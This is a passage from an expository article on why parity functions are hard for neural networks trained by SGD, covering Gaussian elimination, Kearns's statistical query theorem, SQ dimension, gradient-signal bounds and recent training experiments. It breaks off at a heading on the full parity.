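# Learning parities with neural networks trained by SGD: what statistical query hardness does and does not show

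## What is a parity function, and how is one found from examples?

A parity function takes a string of bits and outputs whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. In the learning problem, the positions are unknown, and a learner that sees example strings with their labels must identify the positions, or at least predict the labels of new strings. Linear algebra over the bits 0 and 1 solves this quickly. Neural networks trained in the standard way do badly at it, even for strings of moderate length, and the usual explanation is a theorem that Michael Kearns published in 1998 about learners that receive only approximate averages over the data. The theorem does not fully explain the failure, because work by Emmanuel Abbe, Colin Sandon and others implies that a sufficiently contrived network can learn any parity with the standard training method, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025)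 point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*.

It is convenient to write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one and +1 for a zero. Let n be the length of the string x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and let S be a set of k positions. The parity function on S is the product of the inputs at those positions:

χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ, over all i in S.

Each −1 in the product flips its sign, so the value is +1 if the positions in S contain an even number of ones and −1 if they contain an odd number. There are 2ⁿ parity functions on n bits, one for each S. A parity is *sparse* if k stays fixed as n grows, *dense* if k and n − k both grow, and *full* if k = n. Unless stated otherwise, inputs are *uniform*, meaning that each bit is an independent fair coin flip.

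### Finding S by elimination

In the 0-and-1 notation the same function becomes a linear equation. Write bᵢ for the bits of the string, and let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. The label, also written as 0 or 1, is then

y = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that 1 + 1 = 0. This is the form that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, use as their definition. The bits and the label are known and the sᵢ are unknown, so each labelled example supplies one linear equation about S.

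Take n = 4 and let the secret set be S = {1, 3, 4}. The learner receives four strings:

| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1011 | 1 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |

Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together until unknowns cancel, works here as it does with ordinary numbers. Adding the first equation to the third removes s₁ and leaves s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0. Adding the second equation to that leaves s₄ = 1. The fourth equation then gives s₃ = 1, the second gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so S = {1, 3, 4}.

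A string such as 0111 would not have helped, because it is the bit-by-bit sum of 1100 and 1011, so its label has to be the sum of their labels. Random strings sometimes overlap like this, so the learner needs slightly more than n of them to identify the true set reliably. For any wrong set, pick a position that belongs to either it or the true set but not both. Flipping the bit there changes the label given by one set but not the other, so the two sets agree on exactly one string in each pair that differs only at that position. A random example therefore rules out a given wrong set with probability one half, and that set survives m examples with probability 2^(−m). There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong sets, so the chance that any of them survives is below 2^(n−m). With ten examples more than n, this is less than one in a thousand.

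Solving the equations also takes little computation. For m equations in n unknowns modulo 2, it takes on the order of m·n² steps (*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, 2026), which is cubic in n when m is close to n. For n = 1,000, that is about a billion single-bit operations, which a laptop can do quickly.

A learner who knows that the parity is sparse needs far fewer examples in principle. Only C(n, k) sets have exactly k positions, so by the same counting argument about log₂ C(n, k) examples, roughly k log n, are enough to identify the right one. For n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 candidates, and the chance that any wrong candidate fits 25 random examples is less than one in a thousand. But 25 equations in 50 unknowns have at least 2²⁵ solutions, and elimination does not pick out the one with three ones in it. Testing every candidate does, which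 is easy for 19,600 candidates, but the number of candidates grows like nᵏ.

### Correlation and the Fourier coefficient

Elimination uses the exact labels of particular strings. Many other learning methods repeatedly score a guess and adjust it, and parities are difficult for these methods. The natural score is the *correlation* between two functions f and g with values ±1, which is the average of f(x)·g(x) over uniform inputs. It equals 1 when the functions always agree and 0 when they agree on exactly half of all strings.

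The correlation between two parities χ_S and χ_T is the average of χ_S(x)·χ_T(x). In this product, any position that lies in both sets contributes xᵢ² = 1, which leaves the product of the xᵢ over positions that lie in exactly one of the sets. Because the bits are independent, the average of that product is the product of the averages of those xᵢ, each of which is 0. So the correlation is 0 when S and T differ and 1 when they are the same.

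If S = {1, 3, 4}, the guess {1, 3} misses one position, and its product with the target is x₄, which averages 0. The guess {2} shares no positions with S, and its product with the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄, which also averages 0. Both guesses are right on 8 of the 16 strings. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner who relies on correlations cannot tell from a guess's score which of its positions are correct until the guess matches S exactly.

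For many other functions, a learner can find the relevant bits one at a time. For example, the majority of three bits agrees with its first bit on three quarters of all strings, so a learner can tell that this bit is relevant before finding the other two.

The *Fourier coefficient* extends the same measurement to any function f on bit strings, including functions whose values are not ±1. The coefficient of f on S is

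f̂(S) = the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over uniform inputs.

The 2ⁿ parities are mutually uncorrelated, and there are as many of them as there are n-bit strings, so every function f on n bits is a weighted sum of parities, with its Fourier coefficients as the weights. For example, the majority of three bits equals ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. The squares of the coefficients add up to the average of f(x)², which is 1 if f takes values ±1 (in the example, 4 × ¼ = 1). A ±1-valued function can therefore have a correlation of 0.1 or more, in either direction, with at most 100 parities, however large n is.

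### A small network can express any parity

The networks relevant here can compute parities with suitable weights, so if one fails to learn a parity, there must be another reason.

The simplest neural networks have a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This last operation is written [z]₊, and a unit that uses it is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Shoshani and Shamir state a folklore result that k + 1 ReLU units suffice for any parity on k positions, with weights of modest size (the square root of the sum of their squares is at most 6k^(3/2)).

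The reason is that a parity depends only on how many ones the positions in S hold. Call this count c. In terms of the ±1 inputs it is (k − Σxᵢ)/2, with the sum running over S, so a single unit can compute it as a weighted sum plus a bias. As c goes 0, 1, 2, 3, … the parity goes +1, −1, +1, −1, …, and a zigzag of straight segments passes through those points. Each ReLU unit supplies one bend. For k = 3, four units do the job:

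N(x) = [c + 1]₊ − 3[c]₊ + 4[c − 1]₊ − 4[c − 2]₊

| c | [c + 1]₊ | [c]₊ | [c − 1]₊ | [c − 2]₊ | N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Each additional position in S requires one more unit, and the output weights of these units alternate between +4 and −4. Since a network this small can compute the parity, a network that fails to learn it does so because training did not find suitable weights.

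### How training searches for weights

Training starts from the *initialisation*, the network's weights before it sees any data. These are usually random. Gaussian weights are drawn from a bell curve, and Rademacher weights are +1 or −1 with equal probability. A *loss* measures how badly the network's output fits the label on an example, for instance by the square of the difference. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. *Gradient descent* repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

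For parities, it matters a great deal which examples go into the gradient. The *population gradient* averages over the whole input distribution, here all 2ⁿ strings, which is too many to go through when n is large. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) instead averages over b fresh random examples at each step, where b is the *batch size*. The batch average equals the population gradient in expectation, but any one batch misses it by an amount that shrinks like 1/√b. If individual examples contribute values of size about 1, detecting a population gradient entry of size 0.001 takes a batch of around a million.

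For parities one can see exactly where the hidden set enters. Suppose the network computes N(x) and the loss is the squared difference from χ_S(x). Multiplying out the square and averaging over uniform inputs gives

average loss = (average of N(x)²) − 2·N̂(S) + 1.

Only the middle term, the Fourier coefficient of the network on S, depends on S. Each entry of the population gradient is a derivative with respect to some weight w, so it depends on S only through the Fourier coefficient on S of ∂N/∂w, the rate at which the output changes with that weight. If those coefficients are tiny, the population gradient is almost the same for every S. Shoshani and Shamir simplify the problem further by using −N̂(S) alone as the average loss. This loss is −1 for a network that computes the parity exactly and 0 for a network that always outputs 0.

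### When some labels are wrong

Elimination depends on every label being correct. Suppose each label flips independently with a fixed probability η below one half. On the order of n examples will still usually identify S as the parity with the fewest mismatches. But elimination is no longer a reliable way to find it, because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. Blum and colleagues prove that the sum of r noisy labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^r. In the example with four strings, the equation s₄ = 1 came from adding three labels, so with η = ¼ it would hold with probability 0.5625. With n = 100, elimination routinely adds dozens of equations, and at the same noise rate the sum of fifty labels is correct with probability less than 10⁻¹⁵ above one half.

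Their algorithm, known as BKW, uses a huge number of examples to get shorter sums. It divides the n positions into *a* blocks of equal size and groups the examples by their contents in the last block. Within each group it adds one example to all the others, which turns that block into zeros, then repeats this with the next block. Each round doubles the number of original examples in a sum. After *a* − 1 rounds, each sum combines 2^(*a*−1) examples, only the first block can still contain ones, and the string 1000…0 turns up with probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. The label of that string is a noisy indication of whether position 1 belongs to S. The algorithm collects many such labels from fresh examples and takes the majority, then shifts the strings to test the other positions.

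With a = ½ log₂ n, each sum combines only about ½√n examples. But the blocks are 2n/log₂ n bits long, and the pile has to be large enough to fill groups for every possible block. The running time and number of examples are both 2^(O(n/log n)), against roughly 2ⁿ steps for trying every parity. Blum and colleagues call the improvement small, but it was enough for their purpose, because the algorithm runs in polynomial time if S lies within the first O(log n · log log n) positions, and no efficient learner restricted to approximate averages can find such parities.

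Later algorithms have mostly reduced one requirement by increasing another. Vadim Lyubashevsky's 2005 version needs only n^(1+γ) examples, for a small constant γ, but takes 2^(O(n/log log n)) time. When errors are very rare, parities can still be learned in polynomial time. At a noise rate of (log n)/n, a batch of n examples is entirely clean with probability about 1/n, so a learner can run elimination on fresh batches until one of the answers checks out. At a rate of (log² n)/n, clean batches are too rare for this to work, and as of September 2026 nobody knew a polynomial-time method for that case, according to *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026).

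Sparse parities with noise also seem hard to learn, though less so than general parities. Trying every set of k variables takes about nᵏ steps. The best known algorithm, by Gregory Valiant, runs in n^(ck) for a constant c below 1, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states the conjecture that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a vanishing fraction of k. Barak and colleagues trace the explicit form of the conjecture to Michael Alekhnovich in 2003.

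Nobody has proved that learning noisy parities is hard. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, reports that much effort has produced no efficient algorithm and that most researchers believe none exists. Cryptographers have built both symmetric-key and public-key encryption on that belief. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* that it is still an open question whether the belief can be based on the worst-case hardness of some problem, as the security of the related "learning with errors" problem is.

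## What did Kearns prove about parities?

Kearns came to parities while studying how to learn from data with wrong labels. By the early 1990s, researchers had a handful of learning algorithms that still worked when random errors corrupted some of the labels, but no general method for making an algorithm tolerate noise. Kearns gave one in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (conference paper 1993, journal article 1998). In his method, the learner sees only averages over the data, each with a small error, instead of individual examples. Kearns could recast nearly every efficient learning algorithm of the time in this form. The notable exception was the algorithm for learning parities, and he proved that no algorithm of this form can learn parities efficiently.

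### The statistical query model

In this model the learner has no examples. It sends requests to an *oracle*, an idealised go-between with access to the true distribution of labelled strings. A *statistical query* consists of a *tolerance* τ and a function q(x, y), which takes a string and its label and returns a number between −1 and 1. The oracle replies with a number that lies within τ of the average of q over random labelled strings. Any number in that range is a legal reply, even a deliberately unhelpful one. (Kearns's own queries return 0 or 1, so that the average is a probability. This changes only constants.)

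For example, the query q(x, y) = x₁·y measures the correlation between the label and the first bit. If the label is the majority of the first three bits, the true average is ½, and with a tolerance of 0.1 the oracle may reply with anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Any reply in that range shows that the label depends on the first bit.

A learner that uses only such queries is an *SQ algorithm*. Kearns counts it as efficient if the number of queries grows at most polynomially with n, each q takes polynomial time to compute, and the tolerance shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial in n. The limit on the tolerance keeps the model realistic. A learner with real examples can simulate the oracle by averaging q over a sample, and Reyzin's survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives the sample size needed as order 1/τ², times a logarithmic factor.

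One of Kearns's SQ algorithms learns half-spaces, functions that label a point by which side of a plane through the origin it lies on. When the points are spread evenly in all directions, the error rate of a guessed plane is proportional to the angle between it and the true plane. The learner requests the error rates of n different guesses and works out the true plane from the n angles. This works because a slightly better guess always has a slightly lower error rate, which is not true for parities.

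### Why averages survive wrong labels

Any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that uses it. Since y is always +1 or −1,

q(x, y) = g(x) + y·h(x),

where g(x) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] and h(x) = ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]. Both g and h also stay between −1 and 1.

Now suppose that the labels are noisy, at rate η. For any given string, the noisy label averages (1 − 2η) times the true one. Writing E for an average over random inputs,

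average of q over noisy examples = E[g] + (1 − 2η)·E[y·h].

The learner can estimate E[g] without labels, subtract it, and divide the remainder by 1 − 2η. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, this doubles both the remainder and its error, so the learner needs about four times as many examples. When the learner does not know η, Kearns has it run the algorithm once for each of many guesses of η and keep the hypothesis that best matches the noisy examples.

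Every class of functions with an efficient SQ algorithm therefore also has an efficient algorithm that tolerates noise at any rate below one half. This guarantee does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which is not an SQ algorithm.

### The theorem

Kearns's theorem is that the class of all parities has no efficient SQ algorithm. With its quantifiers written out, it reads as follows.

If an SQ algorithm makes polynomially many queries with inverse-polynomial tolerance, then for every large enough n it fails on some parity. That is, there are a set S and legal replies for the target χ_S that lead the algorithm to a final hypothesis that is wrong on at least a quarter of all strings.

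In this statement, the set S can depend on the algorithm, so different algorithms may fail on different parities. The theorem does not identify any parity on which they all fail.

### The proof

Kearns proved the theorem by computing a variance. Wong's university course report, *Statistical Query Framework*, gives a shorter proof, a few lines long, using Fourier coefficients.

Take one query, split it as above, and let the target be χ_S. The average of y·h(x) is now the average of χ_S(x)·h(x), which is the Fourier coefficient ĥ(S). So

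true average of q = E[g] + ĥ(S).

The number E[g] is the same for every target, so the reply can carry information about S only through ĥ(S).

Few sets can have a large coefficient. By Parseval's theorem, the squares of all 2ⁿ coefficients of h add up to the average of h(x)², which is at most 1. If N sets have coefficients larger than τ in absolute value, their squares add more than N·τ² to the sum, so N must be below 1/τ². For every other set S, E[g] is within τ of the true average, so it is a legal reply.

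For example, let q return 1 if the first bit is a one and the string has an odd label (y = −1), and 0 otherwise. Then E[g] = ¼ and h(x) = (x₁ − 1)/4. The coefficients of h are −¼ on the empty set, +¼ on {1} and 0 on every other set, so the true average is exactly ¼ for every parity except those two. If the tolerance is below ¼, the learner can conclude from the reply ¼ only that S is neither empty nor {1}.

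Suppose the oracle answers every query with E[g]. The learner may choose each query based on earlier replies, but those replies do not depend on S, so it makes the same m queries and ends with the same hypothesis f whatever S is. Each reply is illegal for fewer than 1/τ² parities, so fewer than m/τ² parities are ruled out in total. Unless m/τ² is nearly as large as 2ⁿ, there are at least two parities for which every reply was legal. These two disagree on half of all strings, and wherever they disagree, f is wrong about one of them. Its error rates on the two parities therefore add up to at least ½, so for one of them f is wrong on at least a quarter of the strings.

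An SQ algorithm therefore needs about τ²·2ⁿ queries to learn every parity. If the number of queries m and 1/τ are both polynomial in n, then m/τ² is too, so m falls below this bound once n is large enough.

The learner fails on almost every parity. Its hypothesis f takes values ±1, so f has a correlation above γ with fewer than 1/γ² parities. For n = 60, suppose the learner makes a million queries at a tolerance of 0.001. The replies rule out fewer than 10¹² of the 1.15 × 10¹⁸ parities, and f has a correlation above 0.01 with fewer than 10,000 of the rest. For more than 999,999 parities in every million, f is therefore right on between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of strings, about the same as guessing. Randomizing the learner does not help, because the same count holds for each outcome of its coin flips.

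Kearns fixes a query with values 0 and 1, draws the parity's subset S at random, and finds that the variance of the query's true average is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². For n = 60, the standard deviation is at most 2⁻³¹, about half a billionth. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the chance that the average for a random parity differs from the mean over all parities by more than the tolerance.

### What the bound amounts to in numbers

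With n = 60 and τ = 0.001, the bound is 10⁻⁶ × 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹² queries. The table gives the bound for other values of n at the same tolerance, along with n + 10, a number of random examples that is almost always enough for Gaussian elimination.

| n | Queries an SQ algorithm needs at τ = 0.001 | Examples for elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 30 |
| 40 | 1.1 million | 50 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹² | 70 |
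| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 110 |

At n = 20, a tolerance of τ = 0.001 is small enough that the counting argument gives no useful lower bound. The theorem concerns growth in n, and its bound is meaningful only when 2ⁿ is much larger than 1/τ².

The tolerance matters as much as the number of queries. Blum, Furst and colleagues point out in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994) that the problem becomes easy when the tolerance is zero. The learner can ask for the probability that a random example is a particular string and has an odd label. This probability is either 2⁻ⁿ or 0, so an exact reply reveals the label of a string the learner has chosen. The string whose only 1 is at position i has an odd label exactly when i belongs to S, so n queries, one for each position, are enough to find S. A tolerance slightly below half of 2⁻ⁿ would also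 work, but reaching that accuracy by averaging would take an infeasible number of examples.

Between these extremes, a learner can make fewer queries by using a smaller tolerance. Szörényi's *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (2009) describes a way to do this that nearly reaches the lower bound. For n = 60, the method divides the 2⁶⁰ parities into 2²⁰ groups of 2⁴⁰ each. It then adds up the parities in each group and divides by 2²⁰ to get a function whose average square is 1. This function's correlation with the target is 2⁻²⁰ if the target belongs to the group and 0 if it does not. About a million queries with a tolerance just under 2⁻²¹ are therefore enough to find the group that contains the target. These functions exceed 1 on some strings, but the lower bound still covers them because the proof above needs only an average square of at most 1. At this tolerance, the lower bound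 is 2¹⁸ queries, a quarter of the number that the method uses.

### Parities with few relevant bits

The counting argument works for any family of parities. If the learner knows that S has exactly k positions, only C(n, k) candidates remain. The squares of the coefficients of h on those candidates still add up to at most 1, so

(number of queries)/τ² must be at least about C(n, k),

which is of order nᵏ when k is fixed. For n = 100 and k = 3 there are 161,700 candidates, and a tolerance of 0.01 gives a bound of only 16 queries. For k = 10 the same tolerance gives 1.7 billion.

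At coarse tolerances, a simple method comes close to this bound. For each candidate set T, the learner queries the correlation between the label and χ_T with a tolerance of 0.4. The true correlation is 1 for the right set and 0 for every other, so only the right set can get a reply of 0.6 or more. This takes at most C(n, k) queries, about six times the lower bound.

Sparse parities therefore formally count as efficiently learnable from statistical queries, although the number of queries needed rises steeply with k. Barak and colleagues contrast the order of nᵏ queries needed at constant tolerance with the roughly k log n examples that are enough to determine S in principle. For dense parities, C(n, k) grows faster than any polynomial, and no efficient SQ algorithm exists.

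### The SQ dimension

The only property of parities that the proof used is that they are uncorrelated. Blum, Furst and colleagues turned this into a general measure, the *SQ dimension*. For a given input distribution, the SQ dimension of a class of functions is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all tiny. Blum and colleagues set the threshold for "tiny" at 1/d³, while Reyzin and Szörényi use 1/d. Under uniform inputs, the class of all parities has SQ dimension 2ⁿ with either threshold, since any two different parities have correlation 0.

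Blum, Furst and colleagues proved that a large SQ dimension makes a class hard to learn. With tolerances of at least d^(−1/3), an SQ algorithm needs at least ½·d^(1/3) queries to do even slightly better than guessing. Szörényi later replaced their long proof with one that takes a paragraph. Let A be the set of functions, among the d nearly uncorrelated ones, whose correlation with the query h is at least τ. The correlation of h with the sum of the functions in A is then at least |A|·τ. Because the functions are nearly uncorrelated, the average square of their sum is at most |A| + |A|²/d, and the correlation of h with the sum cannot exceed the square root of that. Together these bounds give |A| ≤ d/(dτ² − 1), or roughly 1/τ². The same holds for correlations below −τ, so an oracle that replies 0 rules out at most about 2/τ² functions per query, and the learner needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries.

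Conversely, a class with small SQ dimension is easy to learn a little better than chance. If a largest possible collection of nearly uncorrelated functions from the class has d members, any target in the class must correlate noticeably with one of them, or else it could be added to the collection. So the learner queries the target's correlation with each of the d functions and keeps the one with the largest reply.

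The measure also shows that other classes are hard to learn when they contain enough parities. A decision tree, which classifies a string by checking one bit after another, can compute any parity of log₂ n bits with about n leaves, and there are more than polynomially many such parities. Blum, Furst and colleagues conclude that no efficient SQ algorithm learns small decision trees under uniform inputs, and that any simple modification of existing methods based on averages would fail too. Reyzin lists very few algorithms that have no SQ counterpart: variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing.

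### What the theorem assumes

Kearns's theorem does not depend on an unproved conjecture, whereas most hardness results in computing assume one, such as P ≠ NP or the hardness of learning noisy parities. The proof counts how many parities each reply can exclude and sets no limit on how much the learner computes between queries, so the theorem would still hold if P equaled NP. It can be unconditional because it limits the learner's access to the data, and a learner given the examples themselves can find the parity easily.

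For the same reason, the theorem does not settle how hard parities are for other kinds of learners. Kearns left open whether every class that can be learned efficiently from noisy labels also has an efficient SQ algorithm. Blum and colleagues showed that some do not, since their BKW algorithm efficiently learns a family of parities from noisy labels that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the first efficient parity learner that is *replicable* for every input distribution, meaning that two runs on separate samples, with the same internal random choices, usually end with the identical hypothesis. The result requires correct labels, but it shows that a learner can be insensitive to the particular examples it draws and still learn a class that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn.

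The proof does rely on four features of the set-up.

The oracle in the proof always returns the least helpful value within the tolerance, whereas sampling errors in real data are random. This difference matters little if each query takes only two values and gets its own fresh examples. Reyzin describes an "honest" oracle that returns the average of the query function over a fresh sample. Ke Yang proved in 2005 that a learner using this oracle needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the SQ dimension. For parities on 60 bits, that is on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

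The theorem limits the size of q because a learner that could use arbitrarily large values could scale up the quantity it was estimating until the tolerance became negligible. Szörényi shows that a single unbounded query with a tolerance of ½ is enough to reconstruct nearly the whole target. Unlimited precision in q causes a similar problem with the honest oracle. If q could return any real number between −1 and 1, and the oracle averaged over a single example, the digits of the reply could encode the entire example. The learner could then collect n + 10 examples and run Gaussian elimination. Whether the theorem covers SGD therefore depends on how accurate its gradients are, as Barak and colleagues note.

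The learner in Kearns's proof fails even though it knows that the inputs are uniform, so the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance of the distribution. But the proof does need a distribution under which the parities are uncorrelated. Szörényi observes that if the distribution puts all its weight on a single string, one query is enough to learn any class.

Kearns's theorem depends on the learner having to handle any of the 2ⁿ parities. The proof counts the candidates that queries exclude, which gives a strong bound only because there are so many candidates. If the family contains a single known parity, χ_S, its SQ dimension is 1, and the learner can output χ_S without making any queries. With two known candidates, one query with a tolerance of 0.4 decides between them. The full parity x₁x₂⋯xₙ is a family of one, since only one set contains all n positions, and an SQ algorithm can output a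 network of n + 1 ReLU units that computes it. So if an ordinary network fails to learn the full parity, Kearns's theorem alone does not explain why.

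## What happens when ordinary networks are trained on parities?

Doubts about neural networks and parities are older than Kearns's theorem. Parity was a central example in *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of the earliest networks. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, count the book among the main causes of scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s.

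### The 2017 experiment

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, drew S at random from all subsets of the n positions and trained a network on uniformly random strings x labeled by χ_S(x). The network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, far more than the n + 1 that are enough to compute χ_S. They used the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − y·N(x)), which is zero when the output N(x) has the same sign as the label y and absolute value at least 1.

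They plotted accuracy against the number of training steps for several values of n. After the same number of steps, accuracy was lower for larger n, and around n = 30 the network did no better than guessing "after reasonable time". At n = 30, Gaussian elimination would find S from about 40 examples.

A random S contains about half of the positions, so the experiment tests only dense parities. It also tests only one architecture, and a flat accuracy curve can't show whether a network will never learn or just needs to train a hundred times longer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore also proved that the gradient depends very little on S.

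### How much of the gradient depends on the target

For any network with fixed weights and a randomly drawn S, the population gradient has one part that is the same for every S and another that varies with S. The theorem bounds the size of the varying part, which is the only part that can guide training towards the right set.

Let g(x) be the list of derivatives ∂N/∂w, one for each weight w, and let G² be the average of the squared length of g(x) over uniform inputs. G therefore measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights, whatever the labels are. The theorem is that

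average over S of ‖gradient for S − mean gradient‖² ≤ G²/2ⁿ,

where the mean gradient is the average over all 2ⁿ sets.

The proof is short for the squared loss ½(N(x) − χ_S(x))². Each entry of the population gradient is a term that doesn't depend on S, minus the Fourier coefficient of ∂N/∂w on S. By Parseval's theorem, the squared coefficients of ∂N/∂w on all 2ⁿ sets add up to the average of (∂N/∂w)², so the squared coefficient on a random set is, on average, 2⁻ⁿ times that total. Summing over the weights gives G²/2ⁿ as the average squared distance between the gradient and the part that doesn't depend on S. The average squared distance from the mean gradient is no larger, because the mean minimizes average squared distance.

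With the hinge loss, the gradient splits into a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part proportional to it, because the label is always +1 or −1. Kearns's queries split the same way. The factor multiplying g(x) in the second part is at most 1, so the same bound holds.

The bound depends on the network only through G, so making the network deeper or wider does not help unless G grows enormously. The theorem also covers any other family of uncorrelated functions, with the size of the family replacing 2ⁿ. It is close to Kearns's variance calculation, with the entries of the gradient as the queries.

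### Thirty bits in numbers

For n = 30 there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, parities. The signal, meaning the part of the gradient that depends on S, has a typical size of at most G/√(2³⁰) = G/32,768.

Each example's gradient has length about G, so the gradient of a batch of b examples differs from the population gradient by about G/√b. With b = 64 the error is G/8, about 4,000 times the signal. With a batch of a million it is G/1,000, still about 33 times the signal. The error falls to the size of the signal only when b reaches 2³⁰, or about a billion.

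| n | Signal as a share of G | Batch size at which the sampling error is as small |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 30 | 0.00003 | 1.1 billion |
| 40 | 0.000001 | 1.1 trillion |
| 50 | 0.00000003 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

At n = 50, the signal is also smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of a number's size.

These figures apply to a single step. If the weights hardly move for many steps, the signals from those steps add up while the sampling errors partly cancel, so the total number of fresh examples matters more than the size of any one batch. For example, a thousand batches of a million examples also total a billion. The table is therefore a rough guide to how much data training needs, and n = 30 is not a hard limit.

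### Larger batches and longer runs

Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023), in *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks*, did get a network to learn dense parities on 30 bits. They wanted to break the noisy-parity problem that some cryptography relies on, so a large share of their labels were wrong. Their network was much like the one from 2017, with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. But they used batches of 131,072 to 1,048,576 fresh examples and replaced plain SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size according to its recent gradients. A run counted as a success when the network reached 80 per cent accuracy on correctly labelled strings. The times below, for n = 30, are averages over the runs that succeeded within three hours.

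| Share of wrong labels | k | Network, one GPU | Elimination on guessed clean examples, 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 12 | 139 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 0.45 | 13 | 374 seconds | 682 seconds |
| 0.49 | 14 | 1,576 seconds | no success in 3 hours |

At n = 30, no run succeeded with 49.5 per cent of the labels wrong. At n = 20, the network succeeded even with 49.8 per cent wrong. It took about 12 minutes, while elimination took an hour and three quarters.

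In these runs, the effect of batch size depended on the *learning rate*, which scales each step. At n = 20 and 49.8 per cent noise, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked with batches of 524,288 and failed with batches half that size. The smaller batches worked at a third of that learning rate. This fits the idea that many short steps can pool their examples, as one large batch does.

The network sometimes failed when data were scarce. Jiang and colleagues trained it for 300,000 steps on a fixed set of 131,072 examples, a fifth of them wrongly labelled. It failed on all three data sets of 30-bit strings with k = 15. With the same number of examples, it succeeded on two of three data sets of 44-bit strings, where S contained only about a fifth of the positions.

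The newest measurements come from *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), which reports more than 50,000 training runs, most of them on parities in which half of the bits are relevant. The paper compares a network of three fully connected layers with a small *transformer*, the architecture behind today's language models. The transformer read the string one bit at a time and had about 35 times as many weights. Both networks were trained on batches of 256 with Adam or a close variant. The table gives the longest strings on which each network reliably learned parities when all labels were correct.

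| Network | Distinct training examples | Steps (at most) | Longest n learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8,000 | 10,000 | 16 |
| Plain | 80,000 | 10,000 | 22 |
| Transformer | 8,000 | 10,000 | 16 |
| Transformer | fresh ones at every step | 10,000 | 10 |
| Transformer | 240,000 | 300,000 | 20 |

The plain network's limit of 22 bits is close to what the signal calculation suggests. It processed 2.56 million examples (10,000 steps of 256), and 2²² is about 4 million. The agreement is probably partly luck, because training reused the same 80,000 examples. The labels of a fixed set determine S, and the gradient over that set can differ from the population gradient in ways that depend on S, so the theorem does not describe this kind of training.

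The theorem does not explain the transformer's results either. With fresh examples, the transformer failed at 12 bits and above, although 2¹² is only 4,096 and it processed 2.56 million examples. The theorem limits only the average signal over all sets. The signal for a typical dense set can be much smaller, since a few small sets may account for most of the average. Paren suggests that more varied data make the gradient updates noisier, which might make it harder for the attention mechanism to find the relevant positions, but has not tested this.

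Some runs failed only because they stopped too early. On 18-bit strings with 80,000 examples, the transformer was at chance after 10,000 steps, even on its training examples, but was perfect on new strings after 100,000 steps. At 22 bits, the largest run still reached only 70 per cent on new strings. None of these runs used plain SGD, which Paren avoided because it is sensitive to the learning rate and had already done badly on parities.

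Transformers may also have trouble with parity because of their architecture. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes a result that a simplified transformer of fixed depth, whose attention picks out a single position at a time, cannot compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with randomly drawn weights almost surely fails to compute parity once the input is long enough. Both results concern unbounded lengths. Paren's transformer did learn parities of 16 and 20 bits, so the architecture was not the obstacle at those lengths.

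### The full parity

The theorem averages over all S, so one particular parity could still be much easier than the rest. The full parity is the obvious one to test because it has no hidden positions to find.

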